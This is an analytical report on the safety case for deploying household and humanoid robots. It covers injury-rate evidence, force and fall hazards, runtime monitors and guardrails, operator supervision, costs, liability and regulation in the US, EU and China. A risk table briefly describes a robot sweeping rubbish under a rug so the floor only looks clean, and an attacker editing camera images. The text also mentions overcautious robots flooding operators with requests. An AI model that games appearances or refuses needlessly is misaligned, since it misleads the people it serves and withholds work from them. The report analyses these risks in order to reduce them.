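Suppose the fleet completes its 1.46 million hours without a serious injury, but remote operators direct the robots' movements for 40% of that time and watch the controller for the rest. The record supports a bound of one serious injury per 487,000 hours for the robots and their operators together. A firm could use this bound in a safety case for a service that keeps the same operators and division of work.

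If the firm wants to remove the operators, it has to exclude the 584,000 teleoperated hours from its evidence about the controller, because the controller wasn't choosing the movements. Those hours are still evidence about hardware, such as how often a motor overheats. Suppose the operators took over 1,000 times during the other 876,000 hours. If one takeover in 100 prevented a serious injury, the controller alone would have caused ten serious injuries, or about 11 per million hours. The firm therefore has to estimate what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo does by simulation.

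The number of takeovers cannot replace that estimate. Zhao and colleagues explain that safety drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger that causes no harm only by luck. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers can become rarer even if dangerous mistakes do not. A company that advertises its low takeover rate also has a reason to discourage its operators from intervening.

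### What rate is acceptable

The limit of one serious injury per million hours was arbitrary. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers works out to about five serious-injury crashes per million hours at 25 mph. People accept that risk because they need to travel, but the natural comparison for a kitchen robot is the person who would otherwise do the chore.

Nobody records how often people do household tasks safely, but a firm could estimate a rough injury rate by dividing hospital-recorded injuries by the hours of housework in time-use surveys. This rate would be an imperfect benchmark because a record that mentions a knife may not show whether the patient was doing housework, and many minor injuries never reach a hospital. Housework also mainly endangers the person doing it, while a robot endangers whoever is nearby. Measuring injuries per hour also favors slow robots. If a robot takes an hour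 to wash dishes that a person washes in 20 minutes, matching the person's hourly rate means three times as many injuries per load.

Appliance makers know how many ovens they have sold, but they can't tell from that how many hours people spent near a hot one. An oven also stays in one place and does one job, unlike a general-purpose robot. Industrial robots move, but a low number of injuries from robots kept behind barriers would be poor evidence that a robot is safe in a kitchen with children.

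Industrial engineers also calculate a probability of dangerous failure per hour for the equipment that stops a machine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a conventional system in which the monitored switches that cut the power contribute about 1.45 failures per billion hours. The humanoid has no equivalent component, so its safety system still has no overall figure. Such a figure would cover only failures of the safety equipment, so it would exclude cases such as a learned controller handing someone a scalding cup while every component works correctly.

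A firm could instead create its own benchmark by running a controlled trial. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) contrasts two arguments that compare robotaxi deployment to a drug trial. A neurosurgeon argues that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works this well, while a critic argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. Drug trials usually have a control group, and a robot firm with a waiting list could create one by choosing by lottery which households get robots first. It could then record injuries in the same way in every household, including those still waiting. Serious injuries would be too rare to compare, but cuts, burns and falls might not be. The comparison would also include injuries the robot prevents by doing the chore.

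### Whether waiting costs lives

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known argument against waiting in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study of self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios. In one, cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and improve to about 90% safer by 2035. In the other, regulators make the industry wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios the researchers tried.

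Early cars save lives in this model because they replace human drivers, who were involved in more than 37,000 deaths on American roads in 2016, and because more driving makes the software improve faster. But the developer or regulator has to know that the cars are 10% safer when they go on sale. Showing a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry, and thought that the best time to launch was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

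The argument transfers poorly to household robots. If people doing chores seriously injure themselves h times per hour, and robots cause r serious injuries per hour, replacing H hours of housework prevents H(h − r) injuries. Robots can prevent at most the Hh injuries that people would have suffered, but there is no similar limit on how many they could add. Suppose people have one serious injury per million hours of housework. A fleet that replaced 1.46 million hours a year would prevent about 1.5 injuries a year if the robots never injured anyone, and would add about 13 if they were ten times as dangerous as people.

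Early deployment could still make later robots safer, but that doesn't justify injuries in the meantime unless the later robots prevent more harm than the early ones cause. If self-driving cars are delayed by a year, people die in crashes that better drivers would avoid, whereas the same delay to a dishwashing robot mostly means that people keep washing dishes themselves. A firm can reasonably argue that customers value the free time, or that a disabled customer values the independence, but it then has to show that those benefits justify the risk.

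Kalra and Groves's argument is stronger where the robot replaces dangerous work, such as cleaning gutters from a ladder or lifting a heavy wardrobe. Both jobs are difficult for today's robots, and Tau excludes them.

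## Can harm be limited when the learned controller fails?

If the controller's mistakes rarely hurt anyone, the kitchen firm could defend deploying its robots without first waiting for two injury-free years. Much of its evidence would then be about features that a controller update doesn't change, such as the weight of the arm, the padding and the software that stops the motors.

### Speed, force and pressure

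An arm of moving mass m and speed v carries kinetic energy of ½mv², so doubling the mass doubles the energy and doubling the speed quadruples it. An arm with an effective moving mass of 2 kg carries 0.25 joules at 0.5 metres per second and 4 joules at 2 metres per second. The firm can therefore reduce this energy more by slowing the arm than by lightening it, though a lighter arm carries less energy at any given speed even if the software fails.

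The force of a blow also depends on how far the surfaces give way as the arm stops. The average force is roughly the energy divided by that distance, so soft covers help by increasing the distance. A 4-joule blow that stops within 2 millimetres averages 2,000 newtons, and one that stops within 2 centimetres of foam averages 200. The person's flesh also gives way, which lowers both figures and narrows the gap between them.

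A force limit that is adequate for an empty hand may be far too high once the robot picks up cutlery, because pressure is force divided by the area of contact. A push of 50 newtons through a padded forearm touching 10 square centimetres of skin produces 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through the tips of a fork, with a total area of perhaps 0.05 square centimetres, produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. The firm also needs different limits for different parts of the human body, set for the most fragile person in the operating domain.

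Trapping someone is a different problem from hitting them, because a motor can keep pushing after the arm has stopped moving. 1X says NEO can lift 68 kg, which takes about 670 newtons, and only software prevents a robot that strong from pressing a hand hard against a worktop. A weaker motor, or a clutch that slips above a set force, would limit the force even if the software failed, but then the robot couldn't lift heavy things. Joints can also trap fingers when nobody has commanded a movement. Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* lists pinch points as a hazard even for someone moving a robot that is switched off.

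How hard existing humanoids can hit is disputed. Ngo reports in *Engineer says he was fired* (2025) that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company for wrongful termination in November 2025. Gruendel says he had warned executives that its robots were strong enough to break someone's skull. Figure denies his allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance, according to Deccan Herald. Published force measurements would settle the technical part of the dispute.

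### Falls and emergency stops

An arm bolted to a bench usually becomes safe when someone cuts its power. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its legs to stay upright, so cutting its power makes it collapse. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, which supplies safety equipment to Agility, warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the emergency stop.

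Walking slowly does little to limit the harm from a fall. Agility's Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, so at half a metre per second it has about 16 joules of kinetic energy. Assuming its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, toppling over releases about 1,100 joules, roughly 70 times as much. This is more than four times the figure for NEO.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Brooks has built humanoids since the 1990s, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with them. He explains that today's humanoids balance by using powerful motors to put large amounts of energy into stiff legs. A robot that recovers its balance removes the excess energy within a few tenths of a second by pushing against the ground, but if it falls, the energy stays in its legs, which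 may swing freely and hit anyone nearby.

Large humanoids can be dangerous even if small ones seem harmless. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and Brooks calculates that it needs at least eight times the energy. When it falls, it releases 16 times the energy, because it weighs eight times as much and falls from twice the height.

One reader suggested that a falling robot could cut its motors to avoid flailing. Brooks replied that by the time the robot detects the fall, its limbs are already moving fast and will keep moving without power. A commenter speaking for Agility, which makes Digit, accepted that separating robots from workers was the normal approach for now. The commenter said a 24-month plan for a robot that could leave its enclosure in industrial settings was "conservative". Brooks answered that all timelines are conservative until they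 aren't. Agility has since announced Digit 5 for 2027, roughly on that schedule, but nobody has yet reported how it performs among workers.

Agility Robotics concedes much of Brooks's case, saying that its robots still fall and that this is acceptable only behind barriers. A 1X representative told Deccan Herald that NEO's mechanisms make it "uniquely safe and compliant around people". NEO's low weight does address part of the problem. 1X could test how much danger remains by dropping the robot on an instrumented dummy the size of a toddler.

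Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* reports that makers of humanoids have told journalists they know of no deaths or serious injuries caused by the robots, although one kicked a small child during a performance in China. This safety record comes mostly from deployments that kept people and humanoids apart.

A controlled stop like Digit's, which finishes before the power goes off, can prevent some falls, but not all, because it requires working joints, enough charge and a second or two of warning. A wheeled base with a low centre of gravity avoids most of the problem. Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal also describes legged humanoids as less predictable than wheeled ones and riskier near people. A kitchen floor is flat, so the firm would need a good reason to use legs there.

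### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor can limit speed and force only when necessary, which lets the robot work faster in an empty room. The learned controller proposes a movement, and the monitor predicts where that movement would leave the robot. It then calculates whether a backup program, such as one that brakes along the current path, could still bring the robot to rest within its limits. If it could, the motors carry out the proposed movement; otherwise, the backup takes over. The backup doesn't have to do the robot's task, such as clearing a table, so engineers can keep it simple enough to check thoroughly.

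For a robot moving towards a person, the monitor could require a distance of at least

D = vτ + v²/(2a) + u(τ + v/a)

where v is the robot's speed, τ is the delay before braking starts, a is the braking rate and u is the speed at which the person approaches. The first two terms are how far the robot travels before it stops, and the last is how far the person walks in that time. In the table, the delay is 0.1 seconds and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second. The braking rates are invented, with gentler braking for the full cup to avoid a spill.

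| Load | Robot's speed | Braking rate | Distance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cup | 1 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.3 m |
| Full cup | 1 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2.4 m |
| Full cup | 0.25 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.6 m |

Few kitchens have 2.4 metres of clear space, so a robot carrying tea near people would have to move slowly nearly all the time. The monitor also needs data on whether the cup is full. If it applies the distance for an empty cup when the cup is full, the robot will brake too late or too hard.

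The braking rule is simple, but the software that detects people usually isn't. Digit 5 uses a learned system for this, running on an onboard Nvidia computer. Agility Robotics says developers should measure how often such models fail, find out why, and keep checking them in service because their performance can drift. With the monitor, the firm no longer depends on the learned controller but may still depend on a learned detector. This is still an improvement because the firm can test the detector on one narrow question and update the controller without changing the detector.

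False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm in 10,000 checks would stop the robot three or four times an hour. A firm under pressure from customers might then relax the alarm threshold.

### The argument for separate guardrails

A developer could instead train the controller to be safe. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen et al., 2026) argues that this isn't enough in open-ended settings. Training may improve typical behaviour, but if the controller makes a dangerous choice in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops the robot from acting on it. The training data also contain few catastrophic failures.

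They also argue that no single outside check is enough. A collision filter cannot detect that a knife makes a handover dangerous, while a language model that reviews plans may be too slow to prevent a collision. They propose a decision gate, which reviews each plan and can reject it or ask the user for clarification, and an action gate, which limits the commands that reach the motors. The controller must not be able to bypass either gate.

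In the paper's main example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. With the two gates working together, the robot slows down and increases its clearance from 0.3 metres, which is enough to avoid a collision, to 1 metre because of the heat. It then puts the pan somewhere further away. The distances are illustrative, and the paper makes a design argument without reporting trials.

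Kim and colleagues want the guardrail to share no parameters or training objectives with the controller, and as little training data as possible, so that the two don't make the same mistakes. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the guardrail is a large model, since models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same data. Large models also take time to respond, so the action gate may have to slow the robot while the decision gate finishes its check.

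Tsai and colleagues accept the need for such layers but describe how each can work as designed and still fail to prevent harm. A robot that has wiped up wet paint might get a new request halfway through rinsing the cloth. If its records list the cloth as cleaned, a monitor that relies on them will let the robot wipe a pale chair with it. Tsai and colleagues propose that a safety restriction should stay on an object until new evidence justifies lifting it, whatever task the robot is doing. Under this rule, the kitchen firm's robot would have to confirm that a knife used on raw chicken is clean before using it on salad.

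They also want a robot to be able to stop a task safely at any point. Before it picks up a full pan, for example, there should be a clear surface within reach where it can put the pan down. It is easier to check for that surface before lifting the pan than when a child is already in the way.

### Plastic on a stove and uncut blueberries

Sinha and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. Contextual hazards include physical dangers, such as a blow, and semantic ones, which depend on what objects are and how people use them. Misalignment means behaviour that goes against people's values or wishes even though the user meant no harm. Adversarial actors are people who misuse the robot or attack its software.

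| Risk | Example | Would limits on speed and force prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hazard | The arm hits someone | Often, or they reduce the injury |
| Semantic hazard | The robot leaves plastic on a stove or gives an infant uncut blueberries | No |
| Misalignment | The robot sweeps rubbish under the rug and leaves the floor looking clean | No |
| Adversarial actor | An attacker edits a warning sign out of the camera image | Only if the resulting harm comes from a hard or fast contact |

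A robot can hand a child a blueberry while staying well within any force limit, and the child can choke on it after the robot lets go. A robot can also put a plastic bowl on a stove without any dangerous contact, and a fire may start later when somebody turns the stove on. According to Sinha and colleagues, semantic hazards like these differ from physical ones in that they depend more on context and the harm takes longer to occur, though they regard the difference as one of degree.

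Engineers can express a physical limit as a set of states that the robot must avoid, such as any position with the arm less than 30 centimetres from a face. A similar set for the risk of a child choking on blueberries would have to account for the child's age, whether the fruit is cut and whether the child is likely to eat it. Engineers would need further sets for peanuts near people with allergies and blankets near heaters. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every such hazard.

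Experiments show that a robot can act on some of these distinctions. Tsai and colleagues describe a filter that restricted a real robot arm differently when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge. In a kitchen set-up, the filter also stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. A second system, CORE, uses camera images to identify unsafe areas and keeps the robot out of them. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, its remaining failures came from misinterpreting the scene or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce the boundary. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers should focus on recognising hazards.

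The 2025 benchmark ASIMOV tests whether a model can tell safe behaviour from unsafe, using dangerous situations generated from pictures of real scenes and from hospital injury reports. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, since hospital reports cover accidents that an engineer might not imagine. A firm can also test a model on thousands of these situations overnight without putting anyone near a robot.

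A good score is necessary evidence, but a robot that answers correctly may still act unsafely. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot's reasoning and its movements may disagree, so a model could explain why blueberries are dangerous and then hand them over. Test questions also supply facts that the robot would have to discover for itself. A written scenario may mention a child's age or allergy, but a camera image doesn't reliably show either. A hot glass can look the same as a cold one, and a robot without a sense of smell can't detect spoiled milk.

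Even a fleet with a very high benchmark score can make many mistakes. Suppose the firm's 1,000 robots each encounter one semantic hazard a day and together recognise 99% of them. The fleet would miss ten a day. Most of those might be harmless, but a benchmark score doesn't show which ones.

The firm can remove some of these hazards without relying on the robot to recognize them. It can exclude serving food to children from the operating domain, or fit a switch that stops the robot from approaching a stove that is on. The switch would not prevent the robot from leaving plastic on a cold stove, so the firm would have to keep the robot away from the stove altogether. Each exclusion makes the robot less useful, and keeping it away from food and heat would rule out much of the work in a kitchen.

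### What an operator can catch

A human operator will immediately understand the danger of uncut blueberries to a young child, if the child is in view and the operator is paying attention. Operators are therefore well suited to catching semantic hazards, which often develop slowly, but poorly suited to stopping a falling robot or a swinging arm, because the accident can be over before they react and their command crosses the network.

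Connections also fail. If each robot has a working link 99.9% of the time, the robots in a fleet of 1,000 running four hours a day will spend a combined four hours a day out of their operators' reach. Each robot must be able to reach a safe state on its own when it loses its link. An early version of Digit could not do this and would fall if it lost contact with its external safety controller. An outage at the operators' office could disconnect every robot at once, including any that are carrying hot pans.

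The number of robots per operator matters even with perfect connections. Suppose robots request help at random, about twice for every hour they work, and each request takes three minutes on average. With five robots per operator, roughly one request in three will arrive while the operator is helping another robot. With ten, nearly three in four will. The firm could set the robots to request help less readily, but they would then fail to ask in some situations where they needed it. Sinha and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which overcautious robots overwhelm their operators with requests.

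If operators are meant to notice mistakes without being prompted, each extra robot leaves less attention for the others. Someone who divides their time equally among five screens is looking away from each one 80% of the time. Attention also tends to fade as the robots improve, because operators come to trust them, as safety drivers come to trust a car. A firm should therefore measure how often operators catch mistakes under normal working conditions, by staging unannounced failures with dummies and props.

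### From failures to injuries

Suppose the controller makes one hazardous mistake every 100 hours. If operators catch 99% of these mistakes, they miss one every 10,000 hours. If one in ten of the missed mistakes injures someone, there is one injury per 100,000 hours. The kitchen fleet runs 1.46 million hours a year, so it would injure about 15 people a year. Even if only one injury in ten were serious, the fleet would be right at the firm's limit of one serious injury per million hours.

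This estimate assumes that operators are as good at catching the worst mistakes as the mild ones. In 100,000 hours the controller makes 1,000 mistakes, and the operators miss ten. If one mistake in ten would injure someone if missed, and the misses are random, about one of the ten missed mistakes causes an injury. But the dangerous mistakes may be the fast ones, which are the hardest to catch. If all ten missed mistakes are dangerous, there are ten injuries, even though the operators still catch 99% of mistakes.

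A runtime monitor that catches 90% of what the operators miss would cut injuries by a factor of ten, as long as the monitor and the operators don't fail for the same reason. If both rely on a camera that has steamed up, neither will detect the hazard. The last row of the table assumes that half of the operators' misses have a shared cause like this, so the monitor misses them too.

| Barriers | Hours per injury | Injuries a year with 1,000 robots |
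|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,460 |
| Operators catch 99%, and their misses are random | 100,000 | 15 |
| Operators catch 99%, but every miss is dangerous | 10,000 | 146 |
| Random misses, plus a monitor that catches 90% of them | 1,000,000 | 1.5 |
| The same monitor, but half of the misses share a cause | 180,000 | 8 |

To support the 99% figure with 95% confidence, the firm would have to stage about 300 hazardous mistakes, and its operators would have to catch all of them. It would need another 300 tests for the most dangerous kind of mistake, because success with dropped spoons is weak evidence of success with scalding tea. The main practical advantage of relying on barriers is that this testing takes a few weeks, while waiting for evidence from injuries would take years. The firm would have to repeat some of the tests whenever it gave each operator more robots or changed the controller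 enough to produce new kinds of mistake.

Physical limits reduce the last factor in the calculation, the share of uncaught mistakes that hurt someone. If the firm lowered that share from one in ten to one in 100, it would have a tenth as many injuries with the same controller and operators. For a robot serving tea, these limits might be a lid on the cup and a lower serving temperature, which would still help when the camera has steamed up and the operator is looking at another screen.

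## What costs, liability and law push developers to do

A lid for the teacup costs the kitchen firm almost nothing, but operators, test kitchens and two more years of trials are expensive. The firm's finances will therefore influence which route it takes.

The cost of data favors different deployment strategies for different tasks. The Allen Institute paid at most $5 for an hour of simulated data, so testing first is the cheap option for rigid objects, which simulators handle well. Tasks involving cloth, food and liquids need real recordings, but customers can pay part of the cost. Suppose an operator costs $40 an hour and a $50,000 robot like Tau's lasts 4,000 hours, or $12.50 an hour. An hour of teleoperation in a laboratory then costs $52.50. In a customer's home, transport might add $20, but the customer pays $30, so the hour costs the firm $42.50. The wage and transport figures are invented,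 but they show how a cleaning service can lose money on every visit and still supply data more cheaply than a laboratory.

One serious injury per 100,000 hours, at $1 million each, adds $10 to the robot's hourly cost and cancels that $10 saving. Because more severe injuries cost more, a firm has much more reason to add testing or barriers when its robot carries boiling water than when it folds towels.

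The main commercial attraction of the supervised route is early revenue, but operators' wages quickly use it up. If an operator is paid $40 an hour, NEO's $499 monthly fee would cover about 12.5 hours of the operator's time, or 25 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. The obvious way to save money is to supervise less, so a firm on this route will be under constant pressure to weaken the safeguard on which its safety case depends. Giving each operator five robots instead of one cuts wages from $40 to $8 per robot-hour, but at the request rate assumed earlier, about a third of requests for help would then arrive while the operator was busy.

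Restricted sites can avoid most of that wage bill, but they have not yet produced much revenue. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in 2025. Among the obstacles the federation lists are the expense of training and maintaining the robots and, above all in industry, doubts about whether they pay for themselves.

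A company with its own factory can deploy robots there without persuading an outside customer. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, can put robots into its own car plants and control the floor, the training and the pace of expansion. In the United States it would also face less legal risk there, because workers' compensation pays injured employees but generally stops them from suing their employer. A worker hurt at a customer's plant can still sue the robot's maker. Owning the fleet helps under any deployment strategy, because the firm can withdraw every robot at once. American customers already get most of their transport and logistics robots as a rented service, according to LiveNews.co.nz.

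### What an injury costs the firm

Liability gives a firm some reason to delay a launch, but perhaps not enough. At $499 a month, 1,000 kitchen robots would bring in about $6 million a year, so a two-year delay would cost the firm about $12 million in revenue. If the robots caused serious injuries at the firm's limit of one per million hours, launching now would lead to about three in those two years. At $1 million per injury, damages would total about $3 million, and they alone would not persuade the firm to wait.

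If the robots were ten times as dangerous, the bill would be $29 million and waiting would be cheaper. But the firm can't tell from laboratory trials whether its robots are that dangerous. A startup can't pay more than it owns, so a claim for $29 million may be little worse for its shareholders than one for $10 million. An insurer that had to pay the whole claim would have more reason to ask for evidence before the launch.

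An accident can cost a company far more than the damages it pays. Cruise, the robotaxi company, was fined only $500,000, but California also suspended its permits, and General Motors later stopped funding it. Home robot sellers generally don't have a permit that a regulator could suspend.

### Investors and the Figure lawsuit

Investors usually push towards early deployment. Ngo reports that a funding round in September 2025 valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024. According to Notebookcheck, the company aimed to deploy 200,000 robots by 2029, with more than $9 billion in revenue. The deployment target is nearly 30 times the number of full-size humanoids the whole industry sold in 2025. Figure could not spend several years testing and still expect to meet it.

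Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former safety chief, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that Figure rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the complaint, adds Gruendel's allegations that he had received a positive review before his dismissal and that Figure downgraded its safety commitments after securing funding. Gruendel suggests that investors may have been misled, and is seeking damages and a jury trial.

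Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and will "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court. No ruling or settlement had been reported by December 2026.

The case is weak evidence about commercial pressure for now. The dismissal came soon after a complaint, which fits Gruendel's account but doesn't rule out Figure's. The safety plans from before and after the funding round would be much better evidence, if the court ever makes both public. Figure's conduct since then doesn't settle the matter either. Figure held its September 2026 trials in rented homes with no families in them, which looks cautious, but the robot fails 44% of its chores, so it isn't ready to sell anyway.

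### What American law requires

No federal law requires a firm to get a regulator's safety approval or produce a safety case before it sells an ordinary home robot, such as one that tidies kitchens. The Federal Communications Commission regulates the robot's radio, but its rules mainly concern interference. A robot marketed for treating patients could count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration might then have to clear it.

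Once something goes wrong, several US agencies can act, and an injured person can sue under state law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall. Firms must report to it within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or may pose an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can fine an employer who exposes staff to a recognised serious hazard. Employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about safety or privacy.

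These powers fit some business models better than others. A robot that a family buys is clearly a consumer product. If a cleaning company brings its own robot and takes it away afterwards, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority is less clear, and workplace rules protect the company's staff but not the customer's child.

Driverless cars face closer supervision, although the federal government doesn't approve each model before sale either. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

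| | Driverless taxi in California | Home robot in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before operation | State permits for testing and for carrying passengers | No general safety approval |
| After an accident | The company reports specified crashes to NHTSA | The firm reports if it has information suggesting a serious hazard |
| Stopping the fleet | The state can suspend a permit; NHTSA can order a recall | The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall |

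The reporting rule matters most for evidence. Outsiders could count 43 crashes in Tesla's robotaxi service because the company had to report even minor ones. If a home robot drops a pan beside a toddler, there is no public record unless the firm decides the event reveals a reportable hazard. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes AV STEP, a proposed federal programme in which approved makers of automated vehicles would disclose how they use simulation, where their vehicles are meant to operate and how they oversee those vehicles. The paper suggests it could extend to other robots, but it isn't clear which regulator would run it. The Californian county proposal to license commercial humanoids would fill a small part of this gap.

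### The European Union's machinery rules

European makers will have more to prove when the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), starts to apply on 20 January 2027. It covers machines that a company sells, gives away or builds for its own use, so a cleaning service can't avoid it by keeping ownership of its robots. It exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. This exemption favours testing before deployment, but it may not cover tests in a rented family home.

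The Regulation also excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. This exclusion covers a dishwasher, but it is unclear from the text whether it covers a 30 kg humanoid that washes dishes, climbs stairs and opens the front door. If it does, other product-safety laws apply instead, so a maker might face stricter rules for a robot in a hotel kitchen than for the same robot in a home with children.

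General-purpose robots also fit poorly into the Regulation because it defines machinery as parts joined together "for a specific application". Perlo and colleagues quote its requirement that an autonomous machine not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This requirement comes close to making the operating domain a legal limit. A firm whose robot moves baskets between two marked points can comply fairly easily, but a firm that promises a robot for any chore would have to specify which chores that includes.

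Makers may assess their own compliance for most machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that need an outside assessor. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and another covers similar systems built into a machine. A safety function carries out a protective measure against a risk. For example, if a table-clearing robot has a learned detector that stops its arm when a child approaches, the detector performs a safety function. The learned controller that moves the arm probably doesn't, because its purpose is to clear the table. The outside assessor may therefore examine the detector without examining the controller, even though the detector is there to protect against the controller's mistakes.

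The definitions also leave "self-evolving" unexplained. The term could cover only software that continues to learn after sale, or it could also include a detector that engineers trained once and then froze. The kitchen firm would be wise to plan for the broader reading, since failing an assessment late is more expensive than booking one early.

The European Commission can add categories to the list if it finds a serious inherent risk and at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Home humanoids arguably meet both of those further conditions already. The Commission considers accidents and serious "close calls" when judging the risk, but member states have to supply that data only every five years, starting in July 2025.

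A July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk obligations to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, according to a summary from the European Parliament. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, under the amendment, most of these obligations will no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. A firm that launches in 2027 will therefore have to meet the Regulation's existing safety requirements without knowing exactly what the AI requirements will be.

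### Europe's new liability rules

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies even sooner, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The Directive treats software as a product. It also keeps the maker responsible for defects from its own updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

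These rules make records much more valuable. If a firm fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the firm proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) cites this as a reason to fit robots with an independent monitor that records their behavior, but it reports no trials of one.

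If the kitchen robot scalds someone, the firm will want to show what its detector registered and what the operator did. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, as Perlo and colleagues note, but an injured person generally has three years to sue. A careful firm would keep the relevant records for longer than a year, which conflicts with any promise to delete video of customers' homes quickly. It could reduce the conflict by keeping sensor readings and commands for every visit, but video only when something went wrong.

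The maker has a defence if it can prove that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict the defence. Developers would have difficulty using it for hazards that researchers have already described in print, such as hot tea or uncut blueberries. Those who build learned controllers may still be tempted to rely on it, because nobody can predict everything such a controller will do.

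### China's deployment drive

China is promoting the deployment of humanoid robots while it writes standards for them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in June the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies began a drive to put humanoids into regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026. The drive also aims for the capacity to deploy on the order of 10,000 robots, more than the number of full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025. This competition adds to the pressure on companies elsewhere to launch early.

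In August the ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028. They would cover terminology, capability grades, testing, safety governance and a unique identifier for each robot. For industry, the draft concentrates on structured and semi-structured workplaces, which suits the restricted-site route. Most of these standards would come after the first large deployments, so early deployments will influence the tests that later robots must pass.

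The ministry has since moved towards binding rules. On 2 December it announced a week-long consultation on plans for nine mandatory national standards, including ones for mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethics. *China Plans a Standard for the Ethical Design of Humanoid Robots* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that the ethics standard would require automatic privacy protection in intimate settings and the irreversible destruction of data when an owner scraps a robot. Robots would also have to remind people that they are dealing with a robot, and ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact. The consultation is about whether to draft these standards, so makers don't yet have final requirements to design against.

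### What a firm can certify against now

The two international standards most relevant to general-purpose humanoids are unfinished. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, such as Agility's Digit. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so further drafts and votes remain. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work, says work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

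The standard won't cover homes even after it is published. It applies only to workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access, and it excludes robots when a human operator alone controls their speed and direction of travel. Many home robots would be excluded for both reasons.

ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, dates from 2014, and its revision was still in final approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). The new edition will cover hazard identification, risk assessment and scenarios of use. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that it sets no binding criteria or test methods for hazards from how people and robots react to each other, such as when a resident might step back from the robot's arm and trip over the dog.

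Until these standards are ready, a firm has to combine older ones.

| Standard | What it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robot arms and their installation | Risks from a robot that moves around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, such as wheeled carts | Robots that must balance |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots in the United States, including daily use | Homes |
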